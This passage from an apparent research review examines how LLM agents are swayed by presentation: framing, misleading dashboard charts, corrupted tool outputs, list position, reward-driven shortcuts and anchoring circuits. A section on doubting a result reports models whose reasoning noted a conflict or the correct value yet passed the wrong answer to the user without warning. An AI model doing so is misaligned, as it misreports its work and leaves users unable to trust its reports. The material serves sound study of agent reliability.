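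Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Reliability" and "Worst case". It named the cards it wanted, read them and then answered. In a further condition it got no cards. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under the gain wording than under the loss wording:

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
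|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with cards than without in 17 of 18 cases. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met that standard. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points with cards, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

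Even the improvement is partly an artefact of the design. Most of the facts on the cards counted against the gamble, so they gave a model that tended to gamble under the loss wording new reasons, unrelated to the wording, to choose the safe option. The format also changed from a single question to a two-step exchange. Comparing two cards with four avoids this second problem. Between those two conditions, the gap shrank for four models and grew for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini.

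Most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one sentence in the outbreak scenario, which stated that 400 people would die for certain. With that wording, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73 percent of runs with cards and GPT-4o in 66 percent. In every other scenario, both chose it at least 96 percent of the time. The models may have recognised a textbook problem or reacted to the mention of death. The two descriptions also may not have been fully equivalent, because the gain version stated only that 200 people would be saved, not what would happen to the other 400.

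Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often under the gain wording. The wording made no clear difference when they opened more. But the students decided how many cards to open, and each topic had only one wording, so this does not show that reading more protects people from framing.

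### Why reasoning models passed another test

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between money gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose roughly as if they were maximizing expected payoff, and the order of the options and the gain or loss framing hardly affected them. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were sensitive to both, and more sensitive to framing than the people were.

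Whether a model reasons before answering explains part of the disagreement. All six models in the card experiment answered without reasoning, and two of them, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were among the models that Ge and colleagues found sensitive to framing. But it cannot explain everything, because some reasoning models passed Ge and colleagues' test and failed others. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in a third of Zhang and colleagues' matched sets. All seven models in Kraishan's experiment, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, responded to framing.

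The difference between the tasks probably matters more. In the money gambles, one option had a higher expected payoff, so a model could work out an answer by arithmetic, whatever the wording. In two of the four card scenarios, the options had the same expected outcome, and in the other two the probability was a range. Zhang and colleagues mostly did not specify how much the person stood to gain or how much risk they would accept. Reasoning may protect a model when it can calculate an answer, but much less when the choice depends on unstated preferences. The position effects in ACES also fit this explanation.

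Ge and colleagues may also have measured something slightly different. They counted a model as consistent if it was as likely to pick an option in the gain version as to reject that option in the loss version. This rule suits gambles in which the payoffs change sign, so that a chance of winning $100 becomes a chance of losing $100, because a good chooser should then switch options. A good chooser should not switch when the same refund rule is described in two ways.

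The answers a study permits also matter. Ge and colleagues offered two options, while Zhang and colleagues also accepted "uncertain", and 98 percent of the changes they found involved that answer. Nobody knows how the models in Zhang and colleagues' study would have answered without that option.

Wording has a large influence of its own. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote a sample of their scenarios in a conversational style, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer in 14 percent of matched runs, although the average over three models hardly moved. In the card experiment's runs without cards, rephrasing the scenarios while keeping the same frame changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

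The direction of the effect also varies between experiments. The models in the card experiment took more risks under the loss wording, as people do. In Kraishan's scenarios, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people, by about a third of the scale on average. A tester who looks only for the human pattern could miss a shift of that size.

Some experiments exaggerate the effect because the two wordings are not equivalent. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models on a vote in which choosing option B is fatal unless enough others choose it. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with one wording and 68.8 percent with the other. But only the first wording stated that a model choosing A would survive. The second only implied this and did not cover an exact tie. The experiment shows that stating a consequence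 instead of implying it can change a decision, which is relevant to tool outputs but is not a pure framing effect.

Ge and colleagues also described some gambles by their probabilities and showed others as a list of 20 or 100 past results. Both formats are common in tool outputs. For example, a monitoring tool can return a failure rate or a log. Conversational models chose very differently with the two formats, while reasoning models changed much less. Some difference is justified, because 20 results give only a rough idea of the underlying probability.

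### Misleading charts

Charts can frame data without any text, and agents often see them on dashboards. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen agents on 140 pairs of browser tasks. In each task, the agent read an overview page and a dashboard chart, then chose an action on a form and submitted it. It might decide, for example, which region needed attention first or whether a trend called for more capacity. The two tasks in each pair differed only in the chart, which was clear in one and misleading in the other, for example because it had two axes with different scales. One of the possible actions was right, one matched the misleading reading of the chart, and one was irrelevant.

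Average success fell from 77.4 percent with the clear charts to 43.2 percent with the misleading ones. The table gives the results for eight of the agents, in percent:

| Agent | Clear chart | Misleading chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61 | 45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 36 |
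| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76 | 29 |

Agents that did well with clear charts were not reliably better at resisting misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with clear charts but lost 42 points when the charts were misleading, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest with clear charts and lost 16.

Comparing the paired runs can show whether these failures were due to chance. Across all thirteen agents, the agent succeeded with the clear chart and failed with the misleading one in 689 of 1,820 pairs. The reported averages imply that the opposite happened in only about 67. In 616 of the 689 failures, or 89 percent, the agent took the specific wrong action that the misleading chart suggested.

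These are errors rather than reasonable inferences, because reviewers had checked that a reader could still work out the right answer from every misleading chart. But not all of them are due to presentation alone. Some charts misled by showing only a selected period or subset, which changes the facts shown as well as their appearance.

Agents sometimes noticed that a chart was misleading. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, the answer the chart suggested. It then listed the shares as 41.2 percent for surface water and 29.8 percent for groundwater, and corrected its choice before submitting the form. A general warning to be careful helped only a little, raising the average success of six agents with misleading charts from 40.8 to 45.6 percent. With a written procedure for checking charts, GPT-5.4 passed 20 tasks it had failed without it, but failed 17 it had passed.

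### How far prompt results carry over

Only the chart benchmark had agents act through a browser, and it shows that a slanted presentation of data can lead to a wrong action. In the card experiment, the model chose what to read and received it in a second step, much like an agent running a search. However, the gain or loss wording was in the original question, and the cards described outcomes both as kept and as lost. The other framing results and the main anchoring results come from plain prompts.

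Testing a model with a single prompt can mislead us about how an agent will behave with tools. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the order of documents mattered much more when models searched than when the prompt supplied all the evidence, so a single-prompt test can miss an effect that appears once the agent has to decide what to read. Such a test can also exaggerate an effect, because the anchor in a laboratory question is often the only number in the prompt, while a flight search returns several fares to compare.

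The prompt experiments show that current models can respond to irrelevant numbers and can respond differently to equivalent wordings, and they suggest which wordings to test. But a designer can't use them to predict how strongly, or even in which direction, a particular agent will react to the same wording in a tool's output. Testing that directly would require placing the same anchor or frame once in the user's question and once in the returned data, with the same model and the same choice. None of these experiments made that comparison. An agent could score well on money gambles and still drop flight C because the refund rule says "you lose 20%".

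## Does an agent trust information more because a tool returned it?

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues found that six language models adopted a wrong calculation in 40 percent of cases when a code tool returned it, but in only 2 percent when the user supplied it. For wrong search results and wrong document summaries, it made little difference whether they came from a tool or the user. Any extra trust therefore seems to depend on the kind of tool, although the tool and user conditions also differed in other ways.

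### Corrupting what a tool returns

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools and changed the part of each tool's output that determined the answer:

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, for example that Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, still held the office.
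- **Sub-agent.** A second language model supplied summaries of papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- **Code executor.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. Software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.25, a correct result of 120 came back as 150, 96, −150 or −96.

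They used two measures:

```
adoption rate = runs whose final answer uses the wrong content
                / runs in which the wrong content reached the agent

override rate = the adoption rate on questions that the model
                answers correctly without the tool
```

A question qualified for the override rate if the model got it right in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The second measure is needed because an agent has good reason to rely on a tool for things it doesn't know. These are the averages over the 14 models, in percent:

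| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Even when the search results gave an absurd answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6 percent of the time.

The models differed most with the code executor. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 5 percent of the wrong numbers and Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8 percent. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60 percent, even though it solved 94 percent of the problems unaided. In a smaller search test with 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 49 and 59 percent and override rates between 33 and 40 percent.

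Larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), by contrast, small Qwen2.5 models that could call a classification tool agreed with it more often as they grew, from 60 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 98 percent at 7 billion. A specialised classifier may well be better at its task than the model that calls it, so agreeing with it is not necessarily an error.

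The search experiment is also weaker evidence of error than it looks, because there were reasons to trust the edited results. Facts can change after a model is trained, and the models adopted the false answer more often for fast-changing facts (77 percent) than for facts that never change (60 percent). The edited results also never mentioned the right answer, and searching again returned equally corrupted results. Many people would believe such results over their own memory. Still, several models answered "Albert II" after searching for the first animal to orbit the Earth, though all 14 could correctly name Laika without searching.

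Arithmetic is a clearer case, because the models could do most of the sums themselves. They could also have tested the tool by printing a number they already knew, since the software altered every number. A reversed sign seems to have made them more cautious, as they adopted 15 percent of results with the wrong sign and 56 percent of those with the right sign.

An agent that gets misleading feedback from a tool throughout a task can do worse than a matched agent that gets no feedback, according to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026).

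### The same content from a user

For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also put the wrong content straight into the prompt. In one version the user supplied it, with words such as "Here's what I found online". In the other it stood under the heading "Context". The table gives adoption rates in percent:

| Content | Returned by a tool | Supplied by the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
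| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Document summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Code output | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The search averages don't show how the models differed. Gemma 4 31B adopted 66 percent of the wrong answers from the tool and 84 percent of those from the user, while GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81 percent from the tool and 75 percent from the user.

Yang and colleagues warn that the conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the interaction. With the code executor, the model was instructed to use the tool, wrote the code itself and could run it again. In the other two conditions it saw a number with no supporting calculation, and it is sensible for a model to ignore such a number and do the calculation itself. The search agents wrote their own queries, while the prompt versions contained a fixed set of passages. The 38-point gap for code therefore can't be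 attributed to the channel alone.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give better evidence that the channel has some effect in arithmetic, because they compared a user's sentence with a tool's observation that reported the same value. They start from the probability q that a model gives each answer before it sees any evidence, and describe the probability p afterwards as

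```
ln[p(v) / p(t)] = w · ln[q(v) / q(t)] + φ
```

Here v is the value the evidence proposes, t is the true answer, φ is the push from the evidence, and w is the weight the model keeps on its original view. A Bayesian reasoner has a w of 1. In all nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, and was lower when the value came from a tool than from a user.

Suppose that a model is choosing between only two answers, that it at first considers the true one 99 times as likely as the wrong one, and that φ is 3. Lowering the weight w from 1 to 0.4 then raises the final probability of the wrong answer from 17 percent to 76 percent.

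In a lookup task, whether information came from a tool mattered less than whether the prompt had drawn attention to it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code assigned to an item and let it abstain. The model gave a planted wrong code in 7 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 24 when it appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages. Bronder then announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and put both in the final message. Opus 5 adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. These rates are too close to 100 percent to show a small advantage for either format. It's also debatable whether these answers were mistakes, because nothing the model could see contradicted the record.

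All these tests concern factual claims, but instructions work differently. Syed and Yasaei (2026) found in *Same Payload, Different Channel* that models mostly treat the text in a tool's output as data rather than as orders.

### Doubting a result and reporting it anyway

Some agents in the experiment by Yang and colleagues seem to have suspected that a tool was wrong. They often made more calls when its output was corrupt, especially with the code executor. But when agents passed on wrong content from a search or a calculation, they warned the user in only 4.2 percent of answers. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in about half of its answers with wrong content from a search, the figure was 1.5 percent.

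The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-30B adopted a wrong number from the code executor in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 percent of these runs and the correct value in 73 percent, yet none of its answers warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong number in 173 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96 percent of them, but it warned the user in only 12 runs.

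These percentages cover only runs that ended with the wrong answer, so we can't tell from them how often doubt led a model to correct itself. The count of conflicts also included remarks about rounding or formatting. The two GPT models mentioned a conflict much less often, in at most 15 percent of the cases with readable reasoning, but their developer releases only summaries of the models' reasoning.

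A model can evidently check a value and still fail to use the result. When Kawada and Kellis tested these two abilities separately on logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. In the code experiment, the instruction to use the tool may have made this worse, because a model could have interpreted it to mean that the user wanted the tool's number as the answer.

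### Instructions, labels and retraining

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt: check the tool's output against what the agent already knew ("compare"), make one different follow-up check if the two conflicted ("verify"), or report conflicts to the user ("disclose"). The table shows the average change for six models, in percentage points. The accuracy figures are for runs in which the tool was right.

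| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 | −3.3 | −9.8 | −4.5 | −9.0 | +0.2 |
| Verify | −4.0 | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −9.8 | +0.1 |
| Disclose | −2.9 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Yang and colleagues prefer "verify" because, on average, it lowered adoption with all three tools and barely reduced accuracy. The effect varied widely between models, however. With the code executor, "verify" lowered GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate by 29 points and left Gemma 4 31B's unchanged.

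The experiment probably understates how much checking can help, because a second search or another request to the sub-agent returned the same falsehood. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable verification tool. The model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a wrong code, although 96 of the trials contained one. The prompt for that run also invited the model to verify, so the tool may not fully explain the result.

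Labels on the search results helped less. When each wrong result carried a "low" reliability label and the prompt told the agent to consider it, adoption fell by 4.0 points, to about 70 percent. A "high" label made no clear difference. Naming a source lowered adoption by 1.7 points for Wikipedia, 1.8 for Reuters, 2.2 for Reddit and 3.0 for X, so it mattered little whether the source was a news agency or a social network. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a reliable effect. Similarly, when Bronder wrapped a record in extra fields that marked it as unchecked, Opus 5 adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 of 24 without the fields. When the record was correct, Opus 5 gave fewer right answers with the fields (3 of 12) than without them (11 of 12).

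Retraining had disappointing results in small experiments by Yang and colleagues, who trained three open models on a few hundred examples or questions each. Training the models to prefer answers that didn't adopt a false result lowered the adoption rate in all three, but by less than 5 points. Training on examples of successful runs raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12 points, or by 10 when the examples included agents resisting false results. Rewarding correct answers lowered the rate in one model and slightly raised it in the other two.

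The last remedy changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A simple classifier could use these numbers to detect almost perfectly whether a calculation had been corrupted, even though the model had accepted the result either way. The researchers shifted the activations in the direction associated with corrupted results. A small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58 to 45 percent and raised its accuracy with corrupted results from 23 to 29 percent. A shift four times as large cut adoption to 3 percent, but accuracy with correct results fell from 100 to 10 percent. Rejecting a wrong result also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the right one, and in Gemma 4 31B even the small shift lowered accuracy with corrupted results from 17 to 7 percent.

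### Text that should not affect the decision

Text returned by a tool can also steer an agent when it contains no claim about the options. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models 24 everyday choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action. In one, an arts centre could try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets first or use it on all eighty at once. Before some of the questions, the models read a report about failures or successes at other organisations.

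Without a report, the models chose the less cautious action 43 percent of the time. The share fell to 19 percent after reports of failure and rose to 69 percent after reports of success. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 50 percent to less than 1 percent after reports of failure. Some of this shift may be reasonable because, according to the report for the card question, short demonstrations had been poor predictors of later faults.

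In two further tests, five open models behaved in ways that are harder to defend. In the first, the models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and they also read reviews of matters such as packaging. The chance of a wrong choice rose from 9 to 20 percent when the reviews criticised the right product or praised the wrong one. Whether a review mentioned a product mattered far more than what it said about it. Praise for the wrong product made the models 19 percentage points more likely to choose it, and criticism made them 17 points more likely.

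In the second test, the models judged false claims about wind power after reading a passage on another subject. For example, they read about a sawmill conveyor that needed frequent oil changes, then judged the claim that turbine gearboxes need an oil change every 500 hours. Acceptance of the false claims doubled from 14 to 28 percent, while acceptance of true ones stayed at 89 percent.

Telling the five models to evaluate external information critically reduced the effect of failure reports from 14 to 9 points but did not reduce the effect of success reports. The instruction also made the models more cautious when they had read no report, which accounts for part of the apparent improvement. Reasoning, tested only on Qwen3-32B, increased the effect of success reports from 31 to 55 points.

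Zheng and colleagues also compared channels by presenting each report either as a document from the user or as a tool's response. The table shows how many points each report moved the models' choices in the expected direction, towards caution after failures and away from it after successes:

| Model | Failures, from user | Failures, from tool | Successes, from user | Successes, from tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
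| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24.4 | −13.9 | 28.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.8 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 8.0 | 19.3 | 8.4 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the report had less of its expected effect when it came from a tool, and in one of those nine the effect reversed. This is the opposite of what happened with calculations. However, the comparison was exploratory and used a single answer format. It also changed the message type, the report's position and the presence of a tool call together, so it can't show which change weakened the effect.

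## Why do language models respond to presentation?

Any explanation has to account for why models from different companies all respond to presentation, but in different ways. The four main candidate causes, which can act together, are the design of the network, its training data, rewards that a model can earn as easily by a shortcut as by careful reading, and sensible inference from labels and rankings.

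### Causal attention and position encoding

Language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and update those numbers in a stack of layers. In each layer's attention step, every token takes in information from other tokens. A causal mask limits each token to itself and earlier tokens, and a position encoding marks where each token is in the sequence. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) notes that the other parts of a transformer compute the same result wherever a document is placed, so the order of documents can affect the output only through the causal mask and the position encoding.

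*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the causal mask favours early tokens, and that the effect grows with the number of layers. The last token takes in the first token both directly and through other tokens that have already taken it in. The proof left out residual connections, which carry each token's numbers past the attention step unchanged. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) showed that these connections favour the end of the text.

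A three-token example shows both effects. Suppose each token spreads its attention equally over every position it can attend to. The table gives the percentage of the last token's final content that comes from each position. In the bottom row, half of each token's numbers bypass attention in each layer.

| Network | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33 | 33 | 33 |
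| Two layers | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| Three layers | 79 | 18 | 4 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32 | 24 | 44 |

The bottom row forms a small U-shape, with the middle token contributing least. Chowdhury found the same shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, by measuring how strongly each of 2,048 tokens influenced the output. Removing the position encoding made almost no difference. A trained version of the network kept the broad shape and added peaks where a new document began. However, a token's influence on the output is not the same as accuracy, and Chowdhury does not claim that training cannot overcome the pattern.

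After training, position encoding matters more. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. The match was equally likely to be in any position, but the networks still favoured early items. Common position encodings weakened this preference by drawing attention towards nearby text. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the resulting bias as the product of competing effects from the mask, the residual connections and the encoding.

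Training data can change this starting point. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the U-shape appeared only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those trained to recall only the last few items did better on items near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together remembered the middle worst.

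Salvatore and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network to recall the whole list. A recurrent network, which reads in order, favoured the beginning as well, but T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. The preference therefore seems to depend on both a task that rewards recalling the whole list and a network that reads in order.

### What became of "lost in the middle"

The U-shape became well known in 2023 as the "lost in the middle" effect, after Liu and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3.5. Later results are mixed. Wadi and Ma's shopping agents neglected the middle of the list. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested five positions for a rule in a coding agent's instructions and found no U-shape, although the experiment could have missed a small one. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose earlier candidates more often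 as the list grew, even though the right answers were evenly spread. Reversing the candidates' number labels did not remove the trend, so the order was probably responsible. Designers can't assume that the middle of a list is always the worst place.

The theory predicts a bias towards the start or end of a text, so it does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns of a page, or why Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place in a JSON list. It also cannot easily explain why Gemini's preference for the top row appeared between a preview and the official release, unless Google changed the network's design as well as its training.

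Training data alone is not a full explanation either. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) compared Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data and found no consistent pattern in the answer letters they favoured.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text (pretraining). Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses (instruction tuning), and often with rewards based on which responses people prefer (preference tuning). *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found stronger cognitive biases in fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning seemed to be a cause.

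Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether instruction data causes these biases by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models. They tuned the pretrained versions of OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on each model's instruction data, three times with different random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including framing and anchoring. If the instruction data caused the biases, models tuned on the same data should have had similar scores.

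Models built on the same pretrained model resembled each other more than models tuned on the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well the models fit into groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the highest score is low, so the groups overlapped a lot. Versions of Llama-2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

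Fine-tuning still affected belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the data were swapped, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but something in the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

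The cause need not be the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. Llama-2 and Mistral have more similar designs, so their result makes the text a more likely cause but does not prove it. The experiment also used a reduced dataset for one of the two sources, and it included only instruction tuning, so it provides little evidence about preference tuning.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, changed the training text directly. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with the description of one language-identification tool, then had the model choose among five tools that could all do the job. This exposure raised the tool's share of choices from 0.6 to 12.8 percent, still below the 20 percent expected from random choice. Nearly all of the increase came in the first third of the training. They leave the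 contribution of preference tuning as an open question.

Later training can also largely remove a position preference. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model that compared pairs of written responses favoured the second one after its initial fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn, then brought its choices close to an even split. This model was a judge rather than an agent.

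### When a shortcut earns the same reward

Agents often learn to use tools through reinforcement learning, and the reward usually depends on whether the agent made the right call, whatever its reason. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, argue that this invites shortcut learning. If the tools keep the same names and order throughout training, an agent that reads their descriptions and an agent that relies on a familiar name or position make the same calls and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor reading the descriptions.

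Consider an invented training set of 1,000 tasks with five tools each, where a correct call earns one point. One policy reads every description and calls the tool that fits. The other always calls the first tool in the list. The table gives their expected scores:

| Training tasks | Reads the descriptions | Calls the first tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool always first, no reading errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
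| Right tool first in 98% of tasks, 3% reading errors | 970 | 980 |
| Tools in random order, 3% reading errors | 970 | 200 |

In the second row, the shortcut of picking the first tool earns more reward than reading the descriptions. If the right tool comes first in a share q of the tasks and reading fails in a share e, the shortcut earns more whenever q is greater than 1 − e. The harder the descriptions are to read, the less often the right tool has to come first for the shortcut to earn more. An agent trained on the second row's tasks could do very well in tests that keep the same order, then choose the right tool in only one case in five when another developer shuffles the tools.

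A real model can also combine the two policies, choosing by position only when the options look about equally good. This would fit the ACES results.

Tajdini and colleagues report that a trained agent's accuracy fell by nearly 25 percent when the interface changed in ways that had not appeared in training. They also cite Gu and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on records of agents' actions increased reliance on the training interface. The second finding is better evidence that training causes this reliance, because an untrained agent might also struggle with a changed interface.

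The same risk exists in models that score options instead of writing text. *Maya a1* (2026) quotes a warning in the training code of one such system, Laya, that the model can learn to prefer certain positions because the scripts do not shuffle the options by default. Another note in the code records that five identical options received scores up to 3.59 apart in one layout. If the system converts scores to probabilities with a standard softmax, the best-placed option would be about 36 times as likely to be chosen as the worst-placed one.

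Shortcuts could explain why models favour different positions, since each developer trains on different tasks and interfaces. This is hard to check for commercial models because their developers rarely publish training data.

### Shortcut or inference?

Rankings and labels are often informative, so a model may have learned to use them as evidence. The same training examples can also teach it a shortcut that looks identical. Unlike a shortcut, an inference should change when the agent learns something new about who arranged the options and why.

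An experimenter could therefore keep the list the same and change what the agent knows about its order:

| What the agent learns | If it is making an inference | If it is using a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The order is random | It stops favouring the first option | It still favours the first option |
| The ranking was often wrong in earlier rounds | It relies on the ranking less | Its choices stay the same |
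| The list runs from worst to best | It favours the last option | It still favours the first option |

A partial change would suggest a mixture, or an agent that did not fully believe or use what it was told.

Existing results suggest that the reason depends on the cue. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 kept most of its preference for the top row even when instructed to ignore position, which looks more like a shortcut. Jhang found no confirmed effect of randomly set defaults, which looks more like inference. The tasks and models differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

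Lists sorted by popularity are harder to interpret because the first item is also the most popular. Most models that Hashemi and colleagues tested showed little preference for early titles when the order was random, which suggests that position explains little of their herding in the sorted lists. But Hashemi and colleagues note that displaying recommendation counts in the sorted lists might have strengthened this preference. Showing the same counts with the least popular song first would help separate the effects of position and popularity.

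### Tracing an anchor through a model

Another way to study causes is to look for the parts of a network that carry an effect. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman did this for anchoring in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026), using base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models 100 factual questions with nine numerical answers each. A sentence before each question said that a slot machine had stopped on one of those answers. In the control prompt, a string of X's replaced that number.

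For each prompt they calculated m, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the anchor. A lower m means that the anchor has become more competitive. They then used attribution patching to find the connections inside the network that lowered m:

1. Run the model on the control prompt and the anchored prompt, and record its activations.
2. For each connection, multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes when that activation changes slightly. The product estimates the connection's contribution without a separate run for each one.
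3. In the most accurate version, average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can mislead.
4. Rank the connections and keep the top few percent. Run the control prompt again, but replace all the other activations with those from the anchored run.

The last step tests the estimates. If the connections that were kept carry the effect, m should stay close to its control value:

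```
share recovered = (m with kept connections − m anchored)
                  / (m control − m anchored)
```

If m were 4 in the control run, 1 in the anchored run and 3.7 in the test, the share would be 0.9.

The researchers averaged this share over circuits of different sizes, from almost no connections to all of them. The best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while methods that ranked whole components instead of connections scored between 0.36 and 0.71. Despite the best method's high averages, small circuits explain much less of the effect in some models than in others. With low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections recovered 92 percent of the gap in the base Qwen model but only 41 percent in the instruction-tuned Llama.

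Most of the selected connections ran between attention components, as most connections in the network do. Links between attention and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, made up a larger share of the selected connections than of the whole network. About two thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a circuit found with one worked almost as well for the other. Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. With low anchors, the connections ranked highest in the tuned Qwen model recovered only 29 percent of the gap in the base model, so fine-tuning had evidently changed which connections mattered most.

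The important connections were mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen, but in earlier layers in Llama. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* also found that anchors mattered only before the middle layers in a Llama model, though it traced ten questions. An intervention at a fixed depth might therefore work in one model family but not another.

*Anchored Answers* (2025) studied the tendency of GPT-2 models to choose the first option, which is a different effect from the anchoring its title suggests. Targeted changes to components inside the models reduced this tendency and improved accuracy. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so those components may not matter in current models.

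These circuits show where a signal travels in a model but don't explain why training produced that path. They also account for only a small part of what an agent does. The anchoring study measured a single answer letter in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the anchor was in the prompt. An agent may reason at length, make several tool calls and act on what it finds. A circuit that shifts one answer may have little influence on the agent's final decision, or its influence may build up over many steps.

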